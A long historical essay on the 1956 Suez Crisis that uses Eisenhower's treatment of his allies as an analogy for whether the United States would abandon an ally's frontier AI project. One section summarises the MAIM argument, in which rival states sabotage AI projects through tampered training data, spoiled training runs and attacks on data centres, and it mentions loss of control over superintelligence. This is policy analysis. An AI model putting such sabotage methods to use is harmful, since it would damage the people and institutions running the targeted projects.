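# The 1956 Suez Crisis and Whether a Patron Would Abandon an Ally's Frontier AI Project

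## What happened at Suez and why it is compared with AI alliances

The Suez Crisis was an international confrontation in the second half of 1956 over the Suez Canal, which runs through Egypt and joins the Mediterranean to the Red Sea. In July, Egypt nationalised the company that ran the canal. Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt at the end of October. Eight days later, Britain and France agreed to a ceasefire under heavy pressure from their main ally, the United States. Their troops had left by Christmas.

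People still cite Suez when they ask how far a country can rely on a stronger ally. Stephens (2026), in *Seventy Years on*, concludes that sentiment between London and Washington could not survive a conflict with America's national interest. A similar question now arises over artificial intelligence. If a country under American protection tried to build AI systems to match the best in the world, a rival might threaten to wreck the effort, and the United States might dislike it too. Would Washington abandon its ally? To answer from the example of 1956, one has to know what President Dwight Eisenhower withdrew from his allies that autumn and what he left in place.

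### From the Aswan Dam to the canal

Gamal Abdel Nasser, Egypt's president and the most prominent Arab nationalist of the day, wanted to build a high dam on the Nile at Aswan. In December 1955 the United States and Britain offered nearly $70 million towards it. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, had agreed to the offer reluctantly, and by the summer he was looking for a way to withdraw it. On 13 July 1956 he told Eisenhower that he did not know what Congress would accept and that American views on the dam's merits had "somewhat altered", according to the memorandum in the U.S. State Department's *452. Editorial Note*. Six days later the United States withdrew the offer. That October an American official defended the decision by citing changes in Egypt's economy, hostile broadcasts and Egypt's recognition of Communist China, according to the U.S. State Department's *315.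 Memorandum of a Conversation, Waldorf Astoria, New York, October 9, 1956*.

Nasser replied on 26 July by nationalising the Suez Canal Company, a British- and French-owned firm, and declaring that canal dues would pay for the dam, according to UN Peacekeeping's history of the crisis. Origins' *The Suez Crisis (1956)* quotes Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, complaining that "the Egyptian has his thumb on our windpipe". Guy Mollet, the French prime minister, also resented Nasser's support for the rebels fighting French rule in Algeria. Both governments started planning for war while they negotiated.

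Eisenhower feared that an attack would turn the region against the West, and he had Dulles spend three months trying to prevent one. Dulles tried two international conferences, an association of canal users and finally the United Nations. On 13 October the Security Council unanimously adopted six principles for a settlement, including free transit through the canal and respect for Egyptian sovereignty. Selwyn Lloyd, the British foreign secretary, thought a deal was perhaps a week away. But diplomacy failed, in part because a deal would have left Nasser in power, and Eden and Mollet wanted him gone.

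### The secret agreement at Sèvres

Britain and France lacked an excuse to attack Egypt. On 14 October a French general, Maurice Challe, proposed one to Eden at Chequers, the prime minister's country residence. Israel would attack Egypt in the Sinai desert and threaten the canal, and Britain and France would then step in, supposedly to separate the two armies. Eden liked the idea at once. From 22 to 24 October representatives of the three governments settled the details in a villa at Sèvres, outside Paris. *The Protocol of Sèvres, 1956* (Shlaim, 1997) reconstructs those three days from diaries, memoirs and interviews.

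Much of the bargaining concerned who would look like the aggressor. David Ben-Gurion, Israel's prime minister, objected that Israel would take the blame while Britain and France posed as peacemakers. He also feared Egyptian air raids on Tel Aviv in the hours before British bombers could destroy Egypt's air force. Lloyd, who attended the first day, wanted no direct cooperation with Israel. Moshe Dayan, the Israeli chief of staff, broke the deadlock by proposing a parachute drop at the Mitla Pass, some thirty miles from the canal, with an armoured thrust behind it. The attack would be large enough to count as a real act of war, and the British and French air forces would join in within 36 hours.

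The resulting protocol had seven short articles. Israel would attack on the evening of 29 October. The next day Britain and France would call on both sides to stop fighting and withdraw ten miles from the canal. They would also ask Egypt to let them temporarily occupy key points along it, a demand Nasser could not meet. Once he refused, they would attack in the early hours of 31 October. Israel would take the western shore of the Gulf of Aqaba, and all three governments would keep the arrangement secret.

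They kept the plan from Washington too. The French at Sèvres thought that the Americans usually reacted late, as in the two world wars, and were unlikely to support a military move against Nasser. When Eden learned that his officials had signed a written record, he sent them back to Paris to have every copy destroyed. The French and the Israelis refused. Eden got rid of the British copy, but the Israeli one survived in an archive and became public in 1996. Lloyd insisted in his memoirs that nobody had colluded, because the British had "merely stated what would be our reactions if certain things happened". The U.S. State Department's *373. Editorial Note* presents that denial alongside the other participants' accounts, which largely agree with one another. Now that the text of the protocol is public, Lloyd's version is very hard to defend.

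### The attack, the ceasefire and the withdrawal

Israel attacked on 29 October, as agreed. The attack surprised American officials. A war scare between Israel and Jordan, the uprising in Hungary and their own presidential election had distracted them, and Origins adds that they had believed friends in the three governments who told them no attack was coming. Britain and France issued their ultimatum on 30 October and, on the same day, vetoed an American resolution in the Security Council that called on Israel to withdraw. They began bombing Egypt on 31 October. The matter then moved to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, and on 2 November it voted 64 to 5 for an American resolution demanding a ceasefire and the withdrawal of forces. Only Australia and New Zealand voted with the three attackers.

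British and French paratroopers landed at the northern end of the canal on 5 November, and troops came ashore from the sea soon afterwards. In military terms the operation was going well. By then, however, the Soviet Union was threatening London and Paris with rockets, and investors were selling the pound. On 6 November Britain and France announced that they would cease fire at midnight. (Histories give the date as 6 or 7 November for this reason. UN Peacekeeping reports the order for midnight on the 6th and then, a few lines later, puts the ceasefire at "7/8 November", which looks like a slip.)

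The US government wanted the troops withdrawn, not just a ceasefire. Harold Macmillan, Britain's finance minister, needed American help to defend the currency. Boughton (2001), in *Was Suez in 1956 the First Financial Crisis of the Twenty-First Century?*, says George Humphrey, the US Treasury secretary, withheld this help until Britain committed itself to leaving. On 3 December Lloyd told the House of Commons that the withdrawal would go ahead without delay. He presented it as a success, saying that Britain and France had stopped a local war and brought about the creation of a UN peacekeeping force. Aneurin Bevan, replying for the Labour opposition, sympathised with a minister who had to "sound the bugle of advance to cover his retreat". The exchange is in Hansard's *HC Deb 03 December 1956 vol 561 cc877-96* (1956).

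The last British and French soldiers left on 22 December. Eden resigned in January 1957, and Macmillan succeeded him. Israel completed its withdrawal on 8 March, according to UN Peacekeeping. Egypt reopened the canal under its own control in April.

### Patrons, ventures and guarantees

In the study of alliances, a *patron* is the stronger state, on which the weaker one depends for protection, money or technology. The United States was the patron of Britain and France in 1956. A state can depend on one ally and be the patron of another. France acted as a patron to Israel that autumn, and Britain had long been one to Jordan.

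A *venture* is a project or operation that an ally undertakes on its own decision. The landing near Port Said was one, and so was Israel's nuclear reactor project at Dimona, in the south of the country, which had nothing to do with the canal. At Sèvres, Shimon Peres, the director-general of Israel's defence ministry, took Mollet and the French defence minister aside and secured their agreement to help build the reactor. The talks concerned a small civilian reactor, but Shlaim writes that Ben-Gurion's ultimate aim was nuclear weapons. Dimona is more like a national AI programme than the parachute drop in Egypt is, because it was a strategic technology project on the ally's own soil.

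A *territorial guarantee* is a patron's promise to defend an ally's territory. It does not oblige the patron to support the ally's ventures. The North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 committed the United States to treat an attack on Britain or France in Europe as an attack on itself, but did not oblige it to help either country in a war they chose to fight in Egypt. The secret Sèvres protocol made a similar distinction. Eden had told the French on 16 October that if Israel attacked Jordan, Britain would have to go to Jordan's aid. In the protocol, Israel promised not to attack Jordan, and Britain promised not to help Jordan if Jordan attacked Israel. Britain was still bound to defend Jordan against invasion. Shlaim judges the arrangement more harshly, calling it collusion against Jordan as well as Egypt.

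A territorial guarantee rests on *extended deterrence*, a patron's threat to retaliate against anyone who attacks its ally. In his statement of 3 December, Lloyd said that a small force had held the Western position in Berlin for ten years because the whole strength of the Atlantic Alliance lay behind it. The garrison could not have beaten the Soviet army, but it was useful because Moscow expected an attack on it to bring retaliation from the alliance.

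Any such relationship carries two dangers. The ally risks *abandonment*, in which the patron fails to give support the ally expected. Macmillan came home from Washington in late September 1956 confident that his American friends would help him keep the pound strong, but in November they refused. The patron risks *entrapment*, in which an ally draws it into a conflict it did not choose. Eisenhower faced the prospect of a world war arising from a plan his allies had hidden from him. To avoid entrapment, the patron may turn to *alliance restraint*, which is action by one ally to stop another from doing something it plans or has begun. Its success depends on *leverage*, the power to change another state's choice by withholding something it needs.

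### The AI question

A *frontier AI project* is an effort to build AI systems at least as capable as the most advanced in the world. Suppose that an ally of the United States starts such a project on its own initiative. A rival state sees the project as a danger and threatens to disable it. The United States also dislikes the project, perhaps because it interferes with American negotiations with that rival. The question is whether the United States, as the ally's patron, would then abandon the ally, and in what sense.

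The best-known statement of the rival's threat is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, a founder of the data company Scale AI. The paper calls the threat Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. If a state races to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and loses control of it, every other state is in danger. If the state keeps control, it may gain a military advantage so large that its rivals survive only at its discretion. A rival therefore has reason to act before the project is finished, whichever outcome it expects. States that understand this should hold back from a bid for dominance.

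Attacks could escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with training data or hackers spoil a training run so that the finished system disappoints for no clear reason. The next steps are open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then physical attacks on the buildings, and finally a wider conflict in which the attacker threatens targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks will probably be unnecessary, because less overt methods are easy enough. The word *strike* can cover any attack meant to disable a project, but a corrupted training run and a bombed building would put very different demands on an ally's protector. MAIM is an argument about incentives, supported by Cold War precedents and by Stuxnet, the computer worm aimed at Iran's nuclear enrichment programme, rather than a record of how states have behaved towards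 one another's AI projects.

The argument is also mainly about superpowers, which can retaliate with sabotage of their own. An American ally may have little ability to retaliate, so a rival deciding whether to strike it would probably look mainly at what the United States was likely to do, although this inference goes beyond what Hendrycks and colleagues argue.

### Three things a patron might do

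"Abandon" is too loose a word for that decision, since it runs together acts with quite different consequences.

The patron might *refuse help*, giving the venture no money, equipment or diplomatic support. The ally then carries on at its own cost if it can. The United States did this when it withdrew its Aswan offer, although Egypt was not an ally. Nasser lost the American money but kept his plan for the dam and looked for another way to pay for it.

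The patron might instead *force the ally to stop* by using its leverage to make continuing worse for the ally than giving up, as Humphrey did to Macmillan. Refusing help and forcing a stop can be hard to tell apart, because a patron may do both by withholding the same thing. Declining to lend to Britain was a refusal of help, but it became coercion when the United States made the loan conditional on British troops leaving.

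Or the patron might *leave the ally exposed to attack* by letting the rival know or suspect that the United States would not respond to a strike. In 1956 that would have meant leaving Britain and France to face the Soviet threats alone. Eisenhower instead ordered the Pentagon to prepare for world war, while increasing the pressure on Britain and France to stop fighting.

These acts need not go together. Forcing an ally to shut down its AI project also removes the rival's reason to strike, whereas only refusing help leaves the project running and the rival as worried as before, so the patron still has to decide whether to protect the ally.

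Eisenhower could oppose the venture without contradicting his commitment to defend his allies, because the venture was in Egypt and the territory he was committed to defend was in Europe. A future president might not be able to separate the two. An ally's data centre would normally stand on its own soil, so a missile strike on it would also be an attack on the guaranteed territory. It is much less clear whether the same would be true of malicious code in a training run.

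## Why Eisenhower opposed his allies' operation

Three months before the attack on Egypt, Eisenhower told Eden that he opposed one. He had sent Robert Murphy, a senior State Department official, to London after Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal. On 30 July Macmillan told Murphy over dinner that the British government had firmly decided to drive Nasser out. He said that three divisions could defeat Egypt within six weeks, and that Britain would pay the cost of £400–500 million even though it could not afford it. Macmillan noted in his diary that he had succeeded in "thoroughly alarming Murphy". *Divided We Stand*, Lucas's history of the crisis based on British, American and Israeli records, notes that Eden and Lloyd were saying much the same, except that they called force a last resort.

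Eisenhower met his advisers the next morning, and almost all of them condemned the British plan. Eisenhower thought the British were "out of date" in supposing that force would still work in such a case. Humphrey said they were trying to turn the clock back fifty years. Eisenhower then wrote to Eden that he could not overstate his conviction that negotiation had to come first. Otherwise, he warned, Americans and most of the world would be outraged, and although early victories might be easy, the eventual consequences might be "far too heavy".

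Eisenhower took unusual care over this letter. According to archival notes in the Office of the Historian's *The London Tripartite Conversations, July 29–August 2*, he kept a single copy and had Dulles carry the original to London. Shortly before Dulles's plane left, Eisenhower dictated a new second page because he feared that in the first version he had hinted too strongly at a special session of Congress. Dulles added a handwritten warning that Washington was asking for a sincere attempt at a settlement and would not be satisfied if Eden went "through the motions" of a conference.

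The letter left open what Eisenhower would do if a sincere attempt failed. But he already had his main objections to an attack in July, before anyone in Washington could have known of a secret agreement with Israel or a revolt in Hungary.

### Washington's own campaign against Nasser

Eisenhower did not want to protect Nasser. On 28 March, four months before the nationalisation, he approved measures that Dulles had drawn up under the code name OMEGA. They were meant to make Nasser realise that he could not work with the Soviet Union as he was doing and still enjoy the best treatment from the United States. The United States and Britain would keep refusing him arms and drag out the talks on the Aswan Dam. The United States would also delay grain, oil and aid. Both governments would strengthen Nasser's Arab rivals, above all King Saud of Saudi Arabia, whom Eisenhower hoped to promote as a leader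 of the Arab world.

Dulles's notes for a later stage, which Lucas found among his papers, list harsher measures, including dumping American cotton to push down the price of Egypt's crop, jamming Egyptian radio, and studying a possible coup in Syria. Dulles still wanted to avoid an open break, which might turn Egypt into a Soviet satellite for good. He meant to leave Nasser "a bridge back to good relations with the West".

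MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, favoured more violent measures than those in OMEGA. Within days of OMEGA's approval, George Young, an MI6 deputy director, described a three-stage plan to two visiting Americans. Britain would change the government of Syria, then hasten the fall of King Saud, whom Eisenhower wanted to build up, and finally act against Nasser, by force if necessary and possibly with Israeli help. Dulles remarked afterwards, "The British are making more drastic plans than we are."

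The nationalisation made the Americans bolder too. The CIA decided to go ahead with a coup in Syria and aimed for the end of August. Lucas writes that by the autumn Washington was working with London on a political, economic and psychological programme to overthrow the Egyptian government, though it refused to join the military planning. It is not clear how firm that aim was. In July a senior CIA officer answered "Certainly not yet" when a colleague asked whether the agency was planning a coup against Nasser.

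The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the American armed services, were closer to Eden's position than Eisenhower was. They thought that the loss of the canal company endangered American bases and NATO, and they wanted the United States to consider military action in support of Britain and France if only force would put the canal in friendly hands. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the navy, argued that "Nasser must be broken", first by economic and political means and, if those failed, by British force with declared American support. In *A hammer on a gigantic pistol being pulled back*, Maloney (2026) writes that Burke presented this as the Joint Chiefs' view at a meeting of the National Security Council. Lucas places the remark at the White House conference of 31 July and cites the minutes, so his date is probably the better one. Eisenhower disagreed with Burke. On 8 August he told Dulles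 that he looked to Dulles for political judgement and to the military for advice on consequences.

In *Message From President Eisenhower to Prime Minister Eden*, Eisenhower explained on 2 September why he rejected Eden's plan even though he shared Eden's dislike of Nasser. He wrote that the West had to keep the canal working fairly and efficiently and stop Nasser from becoming a greater menace, but that these two problems "need not and possibly cannot be solved simultaneously and by the ...". Eden hoped to solve both with one landing, while Eisenhower wanted to settle the canal dispute by negotiation and deal with Nasser later by quieter means.

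### The Arab states and Moscow

He preferred quieter means chiefly because of how other countries would react to an invasion. In the same letter he predicted that force would unite the peoples of the Near East and North Africa against the West, and to some extent those of all Asia and Africa. He thought the damage might last a generation or even a century, especially given "the capacity of the Russians to make mischief". Friendly governments in the region had told him that they would like to see Nasser weakened, but that public feeling would oblige them to take Nasser's side if the West attacked over Suez.

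Dulles had made the same case to Lloyd in London on 1 August. He argued that an attack without the backing of world opinion would make the West lose its influence in every Muslim country, and that the Soviet Union could send weapons and "volunteers" instead of fighting openly.

Eden also feared for Western influence, but he expected the West to lose it by doing nothing. He wrote to Eisenhower on 27 July that if Nasser kept the canal, British and American influence throughout the Middle East would "be finally destroyed". In a September reply quoted by the History Learning Site, Eisenhower called this "a picture too dark". He thought a hasty attack would make Nasser an Arab hero, and doubted that a long dispute would. Nasser did emerge from the war with more prestige, but this is imperfect evidence that Eisenhower was right. Eden could have answered that an invasion halted after two days on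 the ground was bound to make its target look like the winner.

The argument was the same after the war began. At the National Security Council on 1 November, Eisenhower asked how the United States could support Britain and France if doing so meant losing the whole Arab world. Dulles warned that newly independent countries would turn to Moscow if they thought Washington was tied to British and French colonialism. Three days later, officials deciding how to handle Europe's oil shortage were still weighing America's position with the Asian and African countries, as MacArthur (1956) recorded in *Memorandum of a Conversation, Executive Office Building, Washington, November 4, 1956*. Concern for America's standing with these countries appears more consistently than any other motive in the documents from July to November.

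### The UN Charter and Hungary

Eisenhower also appealed to the rule against aggressive war. The UN Charter commits its members to fight only in self-defence, as Breuss-Burgess explains in *The Eyes of the World Are Upon You*. In his September letter Eisenhower said there should be "no thought of military action" until the UN's influence had been fully explored. Britain's legal case was poor. On 27 July the cabinet privately accepted that, from a narrow legal point of view, Nasser had done no more than "buy out the shareholders". It therefore decided to argue that the canal was an international asset that no single country should control.

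That argument was awkward for Washington, which controlled the Panama Canal under a treaty with Panama. If the Suez Canal needed international management, people might say the Panama Canal did too. Dulles tried to keep the two cases separate by basing the talks on the Constantinople Convention of 1888, a treaty on free passage through Suez that had no counterpart for Panama.

Eisenhower's respect for the Charter was sincere but selective. His administration was preparing a coup in Syria that summer, and in early August Dulles agreed with Lloyd that the UN should not supervise the canal. Eisenhower also did not rule out force in every case. On about 28 July he and Herbert Hoover Jr., the under secretary of state, concluded that if the Egyptians seized the canal's foreign pilots, Britain would use force and would "undoubtedly be justified in the eyes of the world". Eisenhower wrote in his diary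 on 8 August that if Egypt proved able to run the canal and meant to respect the 1888 convention, he could hardly find a legal or moral ground for war. Nasser seems to have understood this. He told the American ambassador on 30 July that he would compensate the shareholders and keep the canal running, and was anxious not to give anyone a pretext.

Events in Hungary made the Charter more important in late October. A mass demonstration in Budapest on 23 October had grown into a revolt, and Maloney writes that by the 28th the Soviet Union had moved four divisions into the country from Ukraine. At 4:54 p.m. on 30 October Eisenhower telephoned Dulles to read him a draft reply to Eden. According to the Office of the Historian's *The Israeli Invasion of Sinai and the Anglo-French Ultimatum, October 29–30*, Dulles said it was a "great tragedy" that Britain and France should do this "just when the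 whole Soviet fabric is collapsing". He suggested adding to the reply that the West would be "back in the same pasture as the Soviets in Hungary", and Eisenhower agreed.

On 30 October, five days before the decisive Soviet assault on Budapest, Dulles still hoped that Moscow was losing its grip on Eastern Europe. He complained that his allies were throwing away a great propaganda advantage. Hungary therefore explains some of the urgency in Washington that week, but it cannot explain an opposition that was already three months old.

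### The secrecy and the election

Eisenhower resented that the attack took him by surprise. He cabled Eden on the morning of 30 October, and told Dulles in a note that he did so partly out of astonishment that Eden "should avoid giving us any needed information". The Office of the Historian records that the cable reached the American embassy in London at 4:30 p.m., when Eden was already speaking in the House of Commons.

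Eisenhower gave his fullest account of the deception on 27 November, in a letter to Winston Churchill that van Ee prints in *Dear Winston* (2002). He wrote that early in October all communication from the British and French had "suddenly ceased". American intelligence saw Israel mobilising, and on two successive days he warned the Israelis that the United States would oppose aggression by any power in the region. He was invoking a 1950 declaration in which the United States, Britain and France had promised to resist any attack across the frontiers between Israel and its neighbours. Britain and France were now secretly helping Israel to make such an attack. Eisenhower told Churchill that he learned of the British and French plans from the newspapers.

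Parts of this account are exaggerated. Dulles was in New York for talks on the canal on 5 October, and the Security Council agreed its six principles there on the 13th, so diplomats were still speaking to one another. The British had not hidden their general intention either. Eden told the president on 27 August that British and French military preparations were continuing (*Message from Anthony Eden to Dwight D. Eisenhower on the Suez Crisis*, 1956). Two days later Dulles reported that the British would attack unless Nasser accepted international control of the canal by about 10 September (Office of the Historian, *Memorandum of a Conversation Between the President and the Secretary of State*, 1956). He was well informed, since Eden's cabinet secretary had drafted a timetable in mid-August in which Egypt rejected the proposals on 5 September and the fleet sailed on the 7th.

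In October, Eden hid the date, the pretext and the part that Israel would play. By then Eisenhower had some reason to think that the danger was passing. In an address to the American public after the fighting began, he recalled that some allies had wanted to use force at once in July. "We insistently urged otherwise, and our wish prevailed," he said, according to the text in the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Sinai-Suez Campaign*. He was telling voters that his diplomacy had worked until his allies acted in secret.

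Those voters would choose a president on 6 November. The election had shaped American policy since the spring, though not always in Egypt's favour. In March Dulles had refused to join a British-sponsored defence pact in the Middle East, because a fight in Congress over Israel might be "the one thing" that cost Eisenhower the presidency. In August, Lucas writes, Eisenhower was neither able nor willing to act without Congress in an election year. On 8 October he told Hoover that Suez was probably the "#1 question in the minds of the American people", according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of a Telephone Conversation Between the President and the Acting Secretary* (1956). He wanted a new proposal, perhaps a drastic one, in case the talks in New York failed.

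The election was probably not Eisenhower's main motive. The war began a week before polling day and embarrassed him because he was running as a peacemaker, but he also took a political risk by condemning Israel before the vote. After winning easily on 6 November, he kept up the financial pressure on Britain for another month, though he no longer had an election to consider.

### Whether Dulles misled London

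Eden and his defenders put much of the blame on Dulles, saying he had encouraged the British and then deserted them. Their complaint has some basis. On 13 April, well before the canal was in dispute, Dulles told the British ambassador that if fighting broke out over Middle Eastern oil after every peaceful effort had failed, the Americans would find "a way to be with you". On 1 August he told Lloyd that Nasser must be made to "disgorge what he was attempting to swallow". He also said that Washington did not exclude force if all other methods failed.

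Dulles attached conditions each time. In the same conversation, he told Lloyd he doubted whether the United States could associate itself with an attack launched without genuine negotiation first. Lloyd understood him, but Eden, in Lucas's reading, focused on the word "disgorge" and took the rest as a request to hold a conference for form's sake before invading.

Eden went further in his memoirs and claimed that Dulles had assured him of America's "moral support and sympathy" if Britain and France attacked. No other account of the meeting, including Lloyd's, supports this, and the day after the meeting Eden himself told a journalist from *The Times* that Dulles had made no promise to support force if the conference failed. Lucas concludes that Dulles fostered an illusion that Washington would not oppose Britain if it acted alone, though he did not give Eden unlimited backing. Robert Bowie,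 who ran the State Department's planning staff, described a "cat and mouse game" in which Dulles kept looking for ways to avoid force and Eden for ways to justify it.

Eisenhower also sent some mixed signals. On 12 August, when an official reported that the British were asking to buy American arms, the president favoured saying yes, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of a Conversation, White House, Washington, August 12, 1956, 10:15 a.m.* (1956).

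Eisenhower was much plainer in his letter to Eden of 2 September, which made it clear that he would not support an invasion that autumn. The drafts show that he was also plainer than Dulles. Dulles had written that he could see a reason for Eden to continue his military preparations, although using force was "another matter". Eisenhower struck this out. In the final text, he told Eden that "from this point onward our views on this situation diverge" and that American opinion "flatly rejects the thought of using force".

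Eden's ministers may have thought that American disapproval would not last. On 31 July Lloyd argued for going ahead without the Americans, since they "often followed where others took action". The French at Sèvres also expected the Americans to react late. The secrecy of October fits this explanation better than it fits Eden's complaint, because a government that believed it had Dulles's approval would have had little reason to hide its plans from him.

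### Claims of later regret

Two stories suggest that the Americans came to think they had been wrong. In his memoirs, Lloyd described visiting Dulles in hospital in mid-November 1956. Dulles, who was recovering from a cancer operation, asked him why the British had stopped and not gone on to bring Nasser down. Decades later Richard Nixon, Eisenhower's vice-president, said Eisenhower had come to regard his handling of Suez as a mistake.

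Neither story is strong evidence. Nixon was reporting a private conversation from memory. Lloyd published his story more than twenty years after the event, in the same book in which he denied that anyone had colluded with Israel. Even if Lloyd remembered the question correctly, it does not show that Dulles had changed his mind about the invasion. Dulles had spent the year trying to weaken Nasser, so he could well have opposed the attack and still been exasperated that his allies failed to get rid of Nasser after doing all the diplomatic damage.

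Eisenhower's letter to Churchill is more reliable because he wrote it during the crisis. He agreed that Nasser was a tool of the Soviets, "possibly unwitting". He said that nothing saddened him more than being at odds with his old friends, and that he hoped they could soon wash the incident "off the slate". But he defended his policy, writing that American opinion was strongly against what Britain had done and had "paralleled my own thinking". There is no sign in the letter that he regretted his position.

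### Whether consultation would have changed the outcome

If Eden had described the plan to Eisenhower in mid-October, Eisenhower would almost certainly have said no. Every objection from the summer still applied, and the plan now also depended on an Israeli attack that the United States had promised to oppose. Eden would then have had to drop the plan or defy a direct refusal, and he probably kept quiet to avoid that choice.

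An earlier refusal might still have spared Britain much harm. Eisenhower told Churchill that, having heard nothing from his allies, he had "no recourse" except to declare his support for the UN. With two weeks' notice he could have applied pressure in private, before any troops landed and before he committed himself in front of the General Assembly. The secrecy probably made the American response faster and more public. But Eisenhower opposed the operation because he feared it would drive the Arabs and other new nations towards Moscow and because the allies had no excuse for war that the world would accept, not because they kept it secret.

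Nasser could have given Britain an excuse to attack by closing the canal or holding its pilots, and Eisenhower might then have tolerated the attack or even helped. On 9 August the British ministers planning the operation agreed that it should come in response to "some aggressive or provocative act by the Egyptians". When Nasser did not provide one, Britain and France arranged a pretext with Israel.

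In *Message From Prime Minister Eden to President Eisenhower*, sent after the ceasefire, Eden partly blamed the trouble on the lack of a clear understanding between their governments about the Middle East. That was fair about Nasser, because London and Washington had never agreed on how quickly to move against him or how far to go. But Eisenhower had given Eden his position on the use of force in writing that summer.

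## How American financial pressure forced the withdrawal

Eisenhower's letters had not kept British and French troops out of Egypt. To get them out, he relied mainly on Britain's need for dollars. The United States could easily have supplied the dollars, but it refused for four weeks after the ceasefire.

### Why Britain needed dollars

The British government had fixed the pound at $2.80 in 1949, and the Bank of England was still defending this rate, the *sterling parity*, in 1956. On days when people wanted to sell more pounds at $2.80 than others wanted to buy, the Bank bought the extra pounds. It paid in dollars, which it could not print, from the country's reserves of gold and American currency. If a foreign bank sold another £1 million on such a day, the reserves fell by $2.8 million.

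Letting the pound fall would have stopped the drain, but ministers had strong reasons not to. Boughton writes that they thought the $2.80 rate suited British trade and feared inflation if Britain had to buy oil with more expensive dollars while the canal was closed. They also wanted to hold together the sterling area, a group of mainly Commonwealth countries that traded in pounds and kept reserves in them. A devaluation would have cut the dollar value of those reserves for the second time in seven years.

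Since the late 1940s the Bank had tried to keep at least $2 billion in reserve. It could still have bought pounds with less, but the government announced the reserves every month, and the Bank assumed that markets would take a figure below $2 billion as a sign that devaluation was a serious possibility. Anyone holding pounds would then want to sell before it happened. If the pound later fell to $2.40, someone who had sold £1 million at $2.80 could buy it back and keep $400,000. If the rate held, the seller would lose little more than the cost of the two transactions. Boughton calls this a one-way bet. Each sale used up more of the Bank's dollars, which made devaluation more likely.

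Britain ran a current account surplus in 1956 and 1957, earning more from the rest of the world through trade and similar dealings than it spent. But a surplus builds up reserves slowly, while holders of a currency can sell it in an afternoon. Foreigners held a great deal of sterling, and Macmillan told the House of Commons that sterling financed half the world's trade and payments (Hansard, 1956).

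Foreign firms could damage sterling without speculating, by delaying purchases of pounds they owed and immediately exchanging pounds they received. Economists call these shifts in timing "leads and lags". The Spectator (1956) blamed much of that autumn's loss on overseas traders and bankers who were keeping no more sterling than they immediately needed, and only some of it on outright speculation. Britain had exchange controls to limit such dealings, but Boughton describes them as fragmented and porous.

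Some of these holders may have wanted to leave sterling anyway. Avaro argues in *Zombie International Currency* that foreigners kept using the pound in these decades only because Britain forced them to, through exchange controls and diplomatic pressure. Macmillan, however, told the Commons that the losses came from the international situation and would reverse as it improved. Private investors did eventually return after the crisis, which supports his view over the short run. Either way, Britain had promised to pay dollars to many holders of sterling and could not stop them from claiming the money.

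### How much Britain lost, and when

On 4 December, Macmillan officially reported that the reserves had stood at $1,965 million on 30 November. Working backwards from that figure gives the earlier levels.

| Period in 1956 | Change ($ million) | Reserves at the end ($ million) | Distance from $2 billion ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June | +265 | 2,385 | +385 |
| July–September | −57 | 2,328 | +328 |
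| October | −84 | 2,244 | +244 |
| November | −279 | 1,965 | −35 |

The figure for July to September understates the summer's drain on the reserves because it includes a special receipt from the sale of the Trinidad Oil Company. Macmillan said the quarter's loss would have been about $230 million without the sale, which therefore added some $173 million to the reserves. Had the sale not gone through, Britain would have ended October with about $2,071 million and dropped below the floor in the first week of November.

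Popular accounts often misdate Britain's losses of gold and dollars. In *A War on Two Fronts*, eoinaldo says that Britain lost $57 million in September and $279 million in the first few days of November. The official announcement printed in Hansard's *Gold and Dollar Position* (1956) shows that $57 million was the net loss for a whole quarter and $279 million was the loss for all of November.

Britain lost $85 million in the first week of November, and its total loss for the month reached $200 million on 16 November, according to Kunz (1990), a historian of the crisis's economic side. By then the reserves were about $44 million above the floor. About $194 million of November's loss, or roughly 70%, came after the first week and so after the ceasefire. The run on the pound therefore continued after the ceasefire, and the worst of the financial crisis came during the argument over withdrawal.

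### Why Britain accepted a ceasefire

Britain's reserves alone did not require the cabinet to stop the operation on 6 November. When the cabinet met at 9:45 that morning, the reserves could still fall by roughly $160 million before reaching the floor, which would have taken nearly two weeks at the previous week's rate. General Stockwell, who commanded the landing force, told reporters afterwards that his troops could have reached the southern end of the canal in 48 hours.

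Ministers had already begun to disagree. On 4 November, before the paratroopers landed, Eden had asked the cabinet whether to proceed, wait 24 hours or postpone the landing indefinitely. Lucas counts twelve ministers for proceeding, four, possibly including Macmillan, for the 24-hour delay, and three for postponing indefinitely. Eden was so troubled by the size of the minority that he took three senior colleagues aside and reportedly threatened to resign. They told him nobody else could form a government, and the landing went ahead.

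Britain and France were also losing their official reason for the landing, which was to separate the Israeli and Egyptian armies. Israel had taken its last objective, Sharm el-Sheikh, on 5 November and told the UN that it would stop fighting. Lloyd told the cabinet that Britain needed to keep moderate opinion in the General Assembly on its side, win American sympathy and avoid appearing to give in to Soviet threats. Antony Head, the defence minister, objected that the troops had not yet occupied the canal, which was the government's publicly stated aim.

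Macmillan argued for a ceasefire because of the threat to Britain's finances and oil. Before the meeting, he had told Lloyd that the financial and economic pressure meant they must stop. According to Lucas, Humphrey had told Macmillan that the United States would support Britain's financial measures only if there was a ceasefire by midnight. Macmillan then warned the cabinet that he could not be responsible for the Exchequer unless the fighting ended, and that sanctions would finish the country. He was thinking of UN oil sanctions as well as the reserves. Two days earlier, when Lloyd mentioned that delegates in New York were discussing an oil embargo, Macmillan reportedly exclaimed, "Oil sanctions! That finishes it."

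UN pressure would probably not have forced Britain to stop that morning either. At 8:30 Pierson Dixon, Britain's ambassador to the UN, told Eden he thought he could hold out until the end of the week. Soviet threats worried ministers during their discussion, but by late afternoon the Chiefs of Staff were calling Soviet intervention unlikely. Lucas concludes that the American position mattered most because American support would have removed all the other obstacles. Washington could have arranged loans and oil, warned Moscow not to intervene and slowed the resolutions in the General Assembly.

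That account of the ceasefire is convincing, but it credits American opposition as a whole rather than the run on the pound. The cabinet was divided and had lost its pretext. Its finance minister, once one of the war's keenest supporters, now wanted to stop, partly because he feared what the next few weeks would do to sterling. He did a great deal to persuade the rest of the cabinet.

### Whether Macmillan misled the cabinet

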